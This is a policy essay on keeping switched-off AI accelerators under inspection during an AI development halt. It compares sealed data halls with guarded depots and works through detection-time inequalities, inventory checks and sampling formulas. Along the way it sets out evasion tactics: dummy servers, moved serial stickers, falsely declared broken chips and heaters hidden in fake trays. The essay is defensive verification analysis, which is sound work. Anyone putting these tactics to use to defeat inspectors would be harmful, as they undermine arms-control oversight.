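# Keeping idled AI accelerators under guard: sealing them in place or moving them to bonded storage

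## Why AI accelerators might be idled, and two ways to hold them

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the calculations used in artificial intelligence (AI). NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google makes its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Developers need thousands of accelerators working together to train the most capable AI models. The chips are specialised, expensive and hard to hide in large numbers, so some writers on AI policy have proposed that governments slow AI development by controlling them and, in an emergency, by having most of them switched off.

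Such an order would leave a great deal of expensive machinery idle. Someone would have to make sure that nobody used or removed it during the halt, and that it still worked afterwards. Inspectors could leave the accelerators in their racks with the power off, and rely on seals, cameras and regular visits. Or the owners could send them to guarded depots, which would run much like bonded warehouses. Bonded warehouses are private stores that customs authorities license, and their operators post a financial guarantee for the goods inside.

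### From the chip to the data hall

Accelerators reach a data centre as parts of larger machines, and much of the inspectors' work depends on which unit they count, seal or ship. The smallest unit a technician usually handles is the server tray, a flat metal drawer that holds a few accelerators and the ordinary processors (CPUs) that feed them data. Trays slide into a rack, a cabinet somewhat taller than a person. Rows of racks fill a data hall, a room that supplies them with electricity, cooling and network links. A data centre has one or more data halls.

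NVIDIA's current rack-scale system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs in each rack, according to NVIDIA. GIGABYTE sells a version of it, and the company's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a cabinet 2.3 metres high and 60 centimetres wide, with 18 compute trays and nine trays of switches that link the accelerators. Each compute tray therefore holds four accelerators. The weight is known only second-hand, from Particle.news' *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance-Per-Watt*, a news aggregator's summary that puts it at nearly two tons.

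NVIDIA plans on 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt site. That is 2.5 kilowatts per accelerator and 180 kilowatts per rack, including a share of everything else the site runs. Such a site would have about 556 of these racks, which would weigh roughly 1,100 tons in total if the reported weight is right.

Two features of the design matter for custody. The racks are entirely liquid-cooled, according to a June 2026 datasheet from NVIDIA, so they are useless without a coolant supply and a very large power supply. The trays also have no internal cables or hoses, and NVIDIA claims that technicians can assemble and service them 18 times faster than those of the previous generation, which would help a crew emptying a hall under supervision but would presumably help a thief too.

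### Buterin's short halt

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in *d/acc* that the world acquire the ability to cut its available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years. A year earlier he had argued for speeding up defensive technologies, such as better vaccines and more secure software, rather than slowing the whole field down. Critics worried about AI safety replied that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three after that, which would leave too little time to build the defences. His 2025 proposal was a response to these critics.

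He would try legal liability first, and turn to the cut in computing only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. The cut would come at a critical moment, when a near-superintelligent system showed signs of starting to do things that risked catastrophe, and would be meant to give people time to prepare.

The method Buterin proposes needs no guards. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The signatures would not be specific to any device, so authorising one machine would authorise all of them, and the signatories could not exempt a favoured user. He prefers this to a shutdown by legal order because he expects a legal order to end up with exemptions for armed forces and others. He adds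 that the weekly check-in is enough of a nuisance to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to household computers, and that inspectors could verify the scheme by random visits.

Buterin gives this proposal a few paragraphs in a long essay, with no engineering for the lock. He calls it a stopgap, since he expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today. The larger problem for custody is that the lock would go into newly produced hardware. The accelerators already in data halls do not have it, so a halt that included them would need people on site, at least until someone retrofitted the chips. Buterin's worry about exemptions would then apply in full, because an inspector can seal one hall and pass over the next.

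### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) deal directly with existing hardware in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work in the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, and believe that AI much more capable than humans would plausibly lead to human extinction if built with present methods. Their November 2025 report contains the full text of a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the steps of arithmetic used to measure the size of a training run). An inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body would verify compliance, which requires knowing where the accelerators are.

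Article V therefore gives each government 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find every cluster with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a facility declared to the inspectorate. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100, an older accelerator that performs 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Accelerators count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast network links, or work together on a task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so Scher and colleagues expect the rule to affect very few private individuals.

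The threshold is low relative to current hardware. By NVIDIA's preliminary figures, a Rubin GPU performs 4,000 trillion FLOP per second in the same 16-bit format, or about four H100-equivalents. The table repeats this calculation for the units described above and for the group of eight compute racks that GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* treats as the building block of a hall.

| Unit | Accelerators | H100-equivalents (16-bit) | Share of site power |
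|---|---|---|---|
| One Rubin GPU | 1 | 4 | 2.5 kW |
| Compute tray | 4 | 16.2 | 10 kW |
| Rack | 72 | 291 | 180 kW |
| Group of eight compute racks | 576 | 2,330 | 1.4 MW |
| 100 MW site | 40,000 | about 162,000 | 100 MW |

A single tray is already slightly over the treaty's threshold. In the coarser 8-bit format, which the treaty's formula also allows for, the capacities would more than double, and two loose Rubin GPUs would be enough to reach the threshold. Anyone guarding this hardware has to be able to notice one missing tray among thousands.

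Consolidation does not require every owner to move their accelerators or give up ownership of them. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay where they are if their operators can install the required monitoring and physical security. Clusters under 1,000 have to move into larger facilities, because inspectors cannot watch many small sites, and their owners would keep using them remotely, as cloud customers do now. The draft sets no firm rule for sizes in between, though any site that cannot meet the security requirements has to give up its chips. The draft therefore already includes both guarding accelerators in place and moving them to a guarded site, and chooses between the two mainly by cluster size. Its guarded sites, however, are working data centres, and Scher and colleagues concede that governments might have to build more of them before they could finish consolidating.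 A depot for switched-off accelerators would need far less infrastructure, since it would not have to power or cool them.

The 120 days look optimistic given the paper's own appendix. Under its schedule, governments monitor clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but reach clusters between 16 and 100 only over the following two years. This may matter less than it seems, because the great majority of AI chips are in relatively few large facilities.

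Most of the hardware in declared facilities would keep running, because Scher and colleagues want people to go on using existing AI models. To check that nobody is secretly training new ones, Article VII lets inspectors use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun declared workloads. If the inspectorate judges that its methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must power the hardware off, and inspectors or another mechanism the inspectorate has approved must continually verify that it stays off.

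How much hardware would be idled depends on the state of verification technology, which the authors call nascent. They think owners could probably get around remote monitoring of today's chips, and that the choice for now is between keeping inspectors on site continuously and switching the chips off. Drawing on a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers, they expect adequate security mechanisms inside the chips to take two to five more years to develop. If inspectors were scarce in the meantime, a large share of the world's accelerators could be switched off for the first years of such a treaty.

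Article VII also allows less physical access and more reliance on automated methods at sensitive sites, such as those of armed forces and intelligence agencies. This is close to the slope that Buterin wanted to avoid. Scher and colleagues defend it as necessary to get such owners to accept any monitoring at all, but admit that other parties might find it unfair.

A more basic objection to keeping idle accelerators in any form is that they make breakout quicker. Breakout is a return to forbidden use, open or secret, fast enough to finish before others can respond. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure if everyone had decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them. They still decide against destruction because they think good monitoring can manage the risk and the chips are useful. Their argument is weaker for accelerators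 that are switched off, since these are useful only after the halt, and their value then depends on how long it lasted.

The two proposals call for pauses of very different lengths. Buterin wants one to two years. The treaty would be of unlimited duration, and the proposal for it describes a halt that might last decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. It argues that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough.

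Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty did not exist when they published it. In their reading, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They sketch a hypothetical, gradual route. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration and set up secure communication channels, then confidentially exchange information about the location and capacity of data centres, and then jointly test verification methods. Binding rules on hardware would come only after that. Governments could already choose the facilities that will receive relocated chips, install cameras and train staff before any treaty takes effect.

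### What custody has to deliver

In-place sealing means leaving the accelerators in their racks, powered off, under seals and monitoring. A seal shows afterwards, or signals at once, that someone has gone in, but unlike a lock it does not keep them out. The alternative is to move the accelerators to a depot, a guarded store that holds them for the length of a halt. Either way, the inspectorate, which may be national or international, has to deal with the host government, on whose territory the hardware stands. That government may provide the guards, and it may also have the strongest motive to cheat.

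The first requirement is that nobody uses the hardware. This is the harder requirement to meet with in-place sealing, because electricity, coolant and the network are still within reach, and a large site could complete a forbidden training run within hours of a restart. In a depot the accelerators are of little use to anybody, because one rack needs around 180 kilowatts and a liquid cooling loop, which an ordinary warehouse doesn't have.

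The idled hardware must also not go missing. Diversion means taking or using declared hardware for a purpose the rules forbid, and it can be as small as one tray driven away in a van. Diverted accelerators would have buyers, since Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, though such a wide range suggests that little is known about the true number. Sealing accelerators in their racks avoids a journey during which they would be outside any fixed perimeter. Moving them to a depot requires that journey and then concentrates a lot of valuable hardware in one building.

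The hardware must also still work when the idling ends. Moving two-ton racks, or pulling thousands of trays out of them, risks damaging or mixing up parts, and someone has to reassemble everything before the owner can use it. Sealing the hall spares the owner that work, but technicians may have to break a seal to maintain the cooling system.

This last requirement matters more in a short halt than in a long one, because Scher and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at only a few years. After the one or two years Buterin has in mind, owners would want their machines back quickly and in good order. After ten, they would probably scrap them. Even old chips would need guarding until the halt ended, because they could become more useful for training as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls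 about threefold each year. Their treaty would restrict the research behind that trend, but if the trend continued anyway for five years, one old accelerator could do as much training work at the end of the halt as about 240 could at the start.

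## How quickly misuse must be detected

Inspectors who visit a site once a month may not learn of a theft for up to a month. Whether that is soon enough depends on what the thief could do in the meantime. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has long had a method for judging this, and most of it also works for accelerators.

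### The IAEA's inspection goals

The agency starts with the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material that could be enough for a government to make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. It then estimates the conversion time, which is how long the government would need to turn that material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The conversion time is the basis for the timeliness goal, the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection. This goal determines how often inspectors must visit.

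| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | one month |
| The same, as oxides or other pure compounds | the same | 1–3 weeks | one month |
| The same, in fuel from a reactor | the same | 1–3 months | three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235, or 10 tons of natural uranium | 3–12 months | one year |

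The quantities and conversion times come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary. For the conversion times, the agency pessimistically assumes that the government already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the other parts of the weapon. It also does not count the time to move the material to the plant or to assemble the weapon.

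The goals come from the 2001 edition, in which the IAEA wrote that detection times should roughly match conversion times. The match is loose for metal, because a government that took some the day after an inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the inspectors came back. The one-month goal is still in use. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency reminded Iran of it in July 2025, when its check of the country's highly enriched uranium was overdue.

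The agency may accept longer detection-time goals in a country where it has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities. A government without a hidden conversion plant would presumably have to build one before it could use diverted material in a weapon.

### From conversion time to training time

For idle accelerators, the equivalent of conversion time has two parts: the time it takes to get the hardware running again, and the time the forbidden training run then takes. Detecting the run is of little use if nobody can stop it before it finishes, so the response has to fit into the same period. The condition is:

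detection time + response time < restart time + training time

Detection time starts with the first forbidden act, such as breaking a seal or driving off with a rack, and ends when the inspectorate knows about it. Response time runs from then until someone has stopped the work, for example by cutting the power. The IAEA's rule has no separate term for response time, but it excludes transport and assembly from conversion time, which leaves a little extra time.

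Training time depends on the size of the run and the speed of the hardware:

training time = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × peak FLOP per second of each × utilisation)

Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation, meaning that chips reach half their peak speed in practice. They also assume that the chips calculate in an 8-bit format, in which an H100 has a peak speed of 1,978 trillion FLOP per second. Each H100-equivalent therefore delivers 989 trillion FLOP per second. A cluster of 100,000 delivers about 10^20 FLOP per second and reaches 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for a new training run, in about 2.8 hours.

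The paper's table covers training runs of 10^24 FLOP and 10^22 FLOP, the size at which owners would have to start reporting. The table below uses the same assumptions and adds columns for 10^23 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The draft treaty forbids more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model that existed before the treaty took effect, and 5 × 10^26 FLOP is about the largest run for which anyone had published an estimate by September 2025.

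| H100-equivalents | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 11.7 days | 16 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 11.7 days | 117 days | 160 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |

A real cheat would probably need longer. Scher and colleagues call their settings realistic but optimistic, and spreading a small run efficiently over 100,000 chips is hard. But inspectors should plan for a cheat who has the code and data ready and has rehearsed on a small legal cluster, much as the IAEA plans for a government that has rehearsed with substitute metal.

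The largest runs have probably grown since September 2025. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation used to train leading models grows four to five times a year. At that pace, the largest run in September 2026 would use 2 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP and occupy 100,000 H100-equivalents for eight to ten months. For custody, though, the smallest dangerous run matters more than the largest.

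The significant quantity is the part of the IAEA's method that does not carry over well to accelerators. Half as many accelerators can finish the same run in twice the time, while waiting does not make up for a shortage of plutonium. The amount worth guarding therefore depends on how long a thief could work undisturbed. In 30 days, about 390 H100-equivalents, or 24 compute trays from the Vera Rubin racks described earlier, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. Over a year, two trays would be enough.

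A thief could also take trays one at a time. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion, and looks for it by checking whether the accounts balance over a longer period. Its timeliness goals are meant for abrupt diversion, when a significant quantity disappears at once. Inspectors of idle accelerators would need both fast detection and long-term accounting, because a fast alarm on the main door does little against a technician who takes out one tray each month as scrap.

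### A sealed hall and a depot

Response time is the hardest of the four terms to estimate. Under the draft treaty, a government that suspects another of cheating notifies it, and the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the first government can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The inspected government must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. The procedure can take six days even if the council decides at once.

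The council may also never approve an inspection, because it decides by consensus and its initial members, the United States and China, could each block one on their own territory. Inspectors already posted at a declared site would not need the council's permission to look around, and the draft lets governments skip the slower steps in an emergency. The draft also allows for chips that the council could switch off remotely. Such a switch, or one on a hall's power supply, might cut the response time to about an hour if the people controlling it agreed beforehand on when to use it.

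The next table applies the inequality to a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It assumes, without measurements, that a sealed hall can restart in one day and that hardware stored in a depot takes 60 days to reinstall. The last row assumes that the cheat already has a hall with power and cooling and needs only two weeks to reinstall it.

| Case | Restart plus training | Latest useful detection, six-day response | Latest useful detection, one-hour response |
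|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed hall, 10^24 FLOP | 27 hours | none, always too late | 26 hours |
| Sealed hall, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 59 days | 53 days | 59 days |
| Depot, 10^24 FLOP | 60 days | 54 days | 60 days |
| Depot with a hall ready, 10^24 FLOP | 14 days | 8 days | 14 days |

Monthly visits are far too slow for the sealed hall if 10^24 FLOP is the limit that matters. An owner who broke the seals just after one visit could do about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP before the next, or 250 times the limit. The hall needs an alarm that reaches the inspectorate at once, because restarting takes only a day and the owner could reach the limit about three hours after that. If inspectors needed 24 hours to get inside, the alarm would have to go off within three hours of the first seal being broken.

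A seal that inspectors read only at their next visit would show that a violation had happened, but too late to stop it. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), seals and cameras reduce how often inspectors have to recount material, and some unattended instruments send their data off-site between visits. A sealed hall needs instruments that do this, so that misuse can be detected before the next visit.

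Monthly visits would be enough for the depot. In the worst case, the inspectorate discovers the removal after 31 days and needs six more to respond, which leaves about three weeks to spare. A missed visit would use up that margin. Almost all of the margin comes from the time needed to reinstall the accelerators, and the training adds less than three hours.

The 60-day figure is therefore the one most open to dispute. It is plausible if the cheat has nowhere to install the racks, but the halls they came from may still be standing, with power and cooling, and NVIDIA advertises its current trays as quick to assemble. Under the IAEA's pessimistic assumption that every necessary plant already exists, the last row of the table applies, and inspectors would have to visit every week. The inspectorate could justify monthly visits if it either watched the empty halls or had their owners dismantle the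 cooling, and was also reasonably sure that there were no secret halls. A similar conclusion allows the IAEA to relax its goals for a country.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a contested AI pause in which the monitoring needed to deter a breakout is inversely proportional to the time the cheat needs to succeed. In one example, deterring a rival that could catch up in 4.4 months takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring one that would need 12 months. By that rule, a depot with a 60-day window would need about a fiftieth of the monitoring of a hall with a 27-hour window. The model describes countries racing each other, so the ratio is at most suggestive for a single building.

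### Existing models and uncertain thresholds

The inequality assumes that the danger is training a new model. An owner might instead run an existing model, which would cut the training time to zero. That shortens the sealed hall's 27 hours by only three, but it matters more for stolen hardware. Running a model takes much less bandwidth between chips than training one, so a few stolen trays in a garage could be useful the day they arrived instead of after two years.

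Scher and colleagues would leave existing models in use because, in August 2025, these did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement is now more than a year old, and they accept that controls would also have to cover use once a model existed that could do catastrophic harm simply by running. A government that idled its accelerators in an emergency would quite possibly do so because such a model had appeared, and the inspectorate would then have to stop a restart before it was complete.

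No one knows how large a training run must be before it is dangerous, either. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and chose 10^24 FLOP as a cautious limit. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above that limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A secret run just above the limit using 2025 methods would therefore produce nothing new. A much larger run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take long enough for monthly visits to a sealed hall to catch it.

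The break-even point is about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a hall with 100,000 H100-equivalents and a six-day response. Someone who believes that no smaller run is dangerous can accept monthly visits to sealed halls. For the larger 100-megawatt site described earlier, with about 162,000 H100-equivalents, the break-even point rises to 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

That belief would become harder to defend as a halt went on. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a limit has to fall over time as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, an owner could match the ability of a 58-day run in 19 days after one year and in about six after two. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold on its own. Another advance of that size would reduce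 58 days to eight, perhaps with little warning.

Better algorithms do not shorten the two months of unpacking, cabling and plumbing needed to restart stored accelerators, which is the best argument for depots in a long halt. Low-bandwidth training, which *How to Catch a GPU* also lists as a threat to enforcement, would weaken this argument because a cheat could spread stolen trays over several small sites instead of needing a large hall.

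The inequality also assumes that an inspector who comes in time will notice what is wrong. When the IAEA checks nuclear accounts, it plans for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion where it wants high assurance and 20 per cent where it accepts low assurance. One or two monthly visits fall within the depot's 54 days. The inspectorate would very probably catch the cheat if each visit had a 90 per cent chance of detection, but if each had a 20 per cent chance, even two visits would raise the total to only 36 per cent.

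*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that a verification system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational violator will choose the route where detection is least likely. If an inspectorate put instant alarms on every sealed hall but let broken trays leave for repair uncounted, its detection time would depend on how quickly it noticed trays diverted during repair.

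## Counting the accelerators and checking that they are real

Inspectors can use alarms and visits only to detect changes from a known starting point. If an owner hides 5,000 accelerators or fills some trays with scrap before the inspectors arrive, the recorded total will stay wrong even if the seals work perfectly. The inspectorate therefore needs an opening inventory. It compares the owner's declaration with other people's records, counts the hardware, tests it while it is running, and only then has the owner switch it off.

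### The declaration and the paper trail

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each government must give the inspectorate a register of clusters by the same 120-day deadline that applies to consolidating them. The register lists the location, type and number of the accelerators, the network links between them, and serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". Governments must update it at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving any accelerators, and the inspectorate must approve the move.

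The words "where available" are a weakness for custody, because without identifiers an owner could replace a thousand accelerators with fakes and the total would still be right. For idled hardware, the register would need an identifier for every accelerator, along with its tray, rack and position in the hall. The 90-day update matters less, since the register of an idle site should not change without an approved transfer.

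Article V also treats broken and surplus accelerators as working until the inspectorate certifies their destruction, and it bans unauthorised salvage of parts. These rules would stop a technician from removing a tray each month as scrap, provided inspectors also count the scrap.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, whose members gave each other inventories of their capital ships, and the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons. But server trays are much easier to fake than battleships, so accelerators need more checking than these precedents suggest.

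To check the count, Scher and colleagues propose that governments use distributors' sales and financial records and interview technicians who know how data centres are built. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each new accelerator from the factory to a declared site. Accelerators that have already been sold are harder to trace, and some have passed through smugglers.

Records may also reveal whole sites that an owner left out. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The uncertainty about sites of 1,000 matters because a site that size could reach the treaty's limit in less than 12 days.

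### Counting by eye

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech method for the next step. International inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips do not leave. Governments could start this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in.

Counting the accelerators is manageable. A stock of 100,000 would fill about 1,389 of the Vera Rubin racks described earlier, or 25,000 compute trays. Inspectors would have to stop all movement between halls while they counted, or an owner could show them the same racks twice. Counting trays would not show them the four accelerators inside each one, so they would have to open the tray or rely on its label.

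A current US criminal case concerns labels of this kind. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to divert servers containing restricted NVIDIA GPUs to China. The company is not a defendant. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that it had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on to China.

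When the manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working dummies where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real ones. Some stood in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce, one defendant and a broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies again, using a hair dryer to remove and attach serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded them at work.

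The August audit may have involved very little inspection. The indictment alleges that a defendant supplied photos and videos of the dummies while the auditor was off-site at entertainment that the buyer had paid for (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*). It also alleges that the defendants arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space for everything it had ordered (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026).

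No court is known to have tested this account. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that one defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. Constantin attributes the claim about dummy servers to the indictment, not to the contractor's plea. The company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant had not appeared in court. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave 2 November as the co-founder's trial date. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, published after 13 November, still described the allegations as not established in court.

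If the allegations are accurate, an honest auditor who went to the warehouse, counted the boxes and read the serial numbers might have found nothing wrong, because a sticker identifies a server only if it can't be moved to another one. The case also suggests that the inspected company should have no say in who inspects it, and that photographs are a poor substitute for a visit. TechRadar reports that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told the manufacturer about the diversion before the second inspection. If so, the suspicion did not come from the count.

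The case is more worrying for a depot than for a working data hall. A dummy in a data hall would have to draw power and respond on the network, whereas a depot would hold boxed, switched-off servers with stickers on them, just as the warehouse was supposed to.

### Testing the machines while they run

The most reliable way to check that an accelerator is real is to run a computation on it, because a dummy cannot do an accelerator's arithmetic. This requires power, cooling and a working network inside the hall, all of which are available until the shutdown.

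The inspector first checks each accelerator's identity. This is possible if the accelerator contains a private key, a secret number stored by its manufacturer, and the manufacturer has kept the matching public key. The inspector sends the accelerator a new random number, the accelerator signs it with the private key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. A cheat can't pass this check by moving a label or replaying an old signature.

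Scher and Thiergart discuss using private keys to locate new chips remotely, by measuring how quickly the chips respond to servers around the world. The main security problem they identify is that anyone who extracts a chip's key can fake its location. A stolen key would also let a cheap device answer for an absent accelerator. In discussing how to test AI models securely, they also warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced governments.

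Inspectors should therefore test speed as well as identity. They could disconnect the hall from outside networks, give every accelerator a different calculation at the same moment, and accept only answers that arrived on time. The calculation would have to keep an accelerator fully busy for several minutes, and inspectors would recompute a few of the answers on their own hardware. They would also have to time each accelerator separately, because if 1,000 out of 100,000 were missing, the rest could do the whole job in about one per cent more time, and inspectors who timed only the hall as a whole could easily miss the difference. This is a sketch of a test, not an established procedure.

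Inspectors can also compare the electricity a hall uses with the amount expected from the register. At 2.5 kilowatts each, 100,000 Rubin GPUs would draw 250 megawatts. A thousand missing accelerators would reduce that by one per cent, and 16 by less than 0.02 per cent. If the site meter had an error of half a per cent, inspectors could miss the absence of 500. Meters on individual racks would detect missing accelerators much better, because removing a tray lowers the rack's draw by about six per cent, although an owner could disguise this by putting an electric heater in a dummy tray.

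Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be hard to tell from power consumption what chips are doing when a government is trying to deceive inspectors, but that it could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The opening inventory is easier because inspectors choose the workload and only want to know whether the accelerators are there. Even then, power readings would be more useful for deciding which racks to open than for proving that the accelerators are present.

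Once a rack has passed, the owner should switch it off and the inspectors should seal it immediately, because someone could swap trays before it is sealed. Inspectors cannot test the accelerators while they are off. They could restart a sealed hall to repeat the test, but that would break the seals and briefly restore the capacity they are there to keep idle. They could not repeat the test in a depot, because a depot could not run the racks.

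In an emergency, the shutdown could come before the tests. A government that halted AI computing because of a dangerous model would want the power off at once. Inspectors would then have to restart the racks one at a time, disconnected from each other, to test them. Ten teams each testing eight racks a day would need more than 17 days to get through 1,389 racks.

The test does not work on broken accelerators, which gives a dishonest owner a reason to declare working ones broken and replace them with fakes. If one per cent of 100,000 H100s were declared broken, inspectors could check those 1,000 chips only by opening the machines. That is more than twice the 390 chips that could reach the treaty's limit in a month.

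### How many to check

Software can test all 100,000 accelerators in a hall nearly as easily as 300. Opening trays by hand is slow, however, and inspectors would have to rely on a random sample. The standard approximation for the sample size is:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items in the hall, d is the number of missing or fake items the inspectors want to be able to find, and n is the number of items they have to check. β (beta) is the highest chance they will accept of finding none of the missing or fake items, so β is 0.05 for a 95 per cent chance of detection.

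If inspectors pick n of N items at random, any particular missing item goes undetected with probability 1 − n/N, and all d missing items go undetected with probability about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. The true probability of failing to detect all d is slightly lower because inspectors do not pick the same item twice, so the formula is conservative.

With 100,000 accelerators, inspectors need 300 checks for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 1,000. To detect a loss of 16, the draft treaty's threshold for a cluster of H100s, they need about 17,000 checks. Lowering the chance of detection to the IAEA's 90 per cent only reduces this to 13,400.

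The next table applies the same formula to Vera Rubin trays and racks. The figure of 24 trays comes from the earlier calculation for a forbidden 30-day run.

| Missing or fake | Inspectors choose from | Checks for 95 per cent detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 accelerators | 100,000 accelerators | 300 |
| 16 accelerators | 100,000 accelerators | 17,000 |
| 14 whole racks (1,008 accelerators) | 1,389 racks | 268 |
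| 24 compute trays | 25,000 trays | 2,900 |
| 1 compute tray | 25,000 trays | 23,750 |

One missing tray is enough to exceed the treaty's threshold, so inspectors have to check nearly all the trays to be reasonably sure of noticing that one is gone.

The first two rows apply whether the missing accelerators are spread out or concentrated in a few racks, as long as inspectors choose individual accelerators at random from the whole hall. Three hundred random picks would fall in about 270 different racks. Choosing a few racks and checking everything in them takes less effort, but it is likely to miss a theft concentrated in a few racks. Five racks contain 360 accelerators, and checking them all would detect the theft more than 99 per cent of the time if a thief had swapped one accelerator in each of 1,000 racks. If the thief had instead filled 14 racks with dummies, the chance would be about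 five per cent.

An owner who knows how the inspectors work will choose whichever pattern of losses they are worst at finding. If the missing accelerators are clustered in a few racks, checking one accelerator in each of 268 racks works far better than checking every accelerator in five racks.

Small clustered losses still take a lot of work to find. Sixteen Rubin GPUs fill four trays. If inspectors know that accelerators are removed a whole tray at a time, they can check one per tray, which reduces the number of accelerators to check from 17,000 to about 13,200. If all four trays came from the same rack, inspectors who sampled by rack would have to visit 95 per cent of the racks, however thoroughly they checked each one.

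The formula also assumes that inspectors never mistake a fake for a real accelerator. If an inspector recognises only one fake in ten, finding a loss of 1,000 takes about 3,000 checks, and even checking all 100,000 accelerators gives only an 81 per cent chance of noticing a loss of 16. If the copies are good enough to fool every inspector, more checks do not help.

With a better test, a small sample can be enough. American prosecutors allege that the real servers were already gone from the warehouse they describe. Even if only half of the servers there had been dummies, switching on five at random would have had about a 97 per cent chance of exposing at least one.

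### Re-verification

Inspectors can rely on an old count as long as the seal holds. If it fails, they have to re-verify the items behind it by checking them again and comparing them with the register. The amount of work depends on where the seals are. If the seal on one rack fails, inspectors have 18 trays to check, but if the only seal was on the door of the hall, they have 1,389 racks. If a camera fails, inspectors can check the rack seals and, if these are intact and genuine, leave the trays alone.

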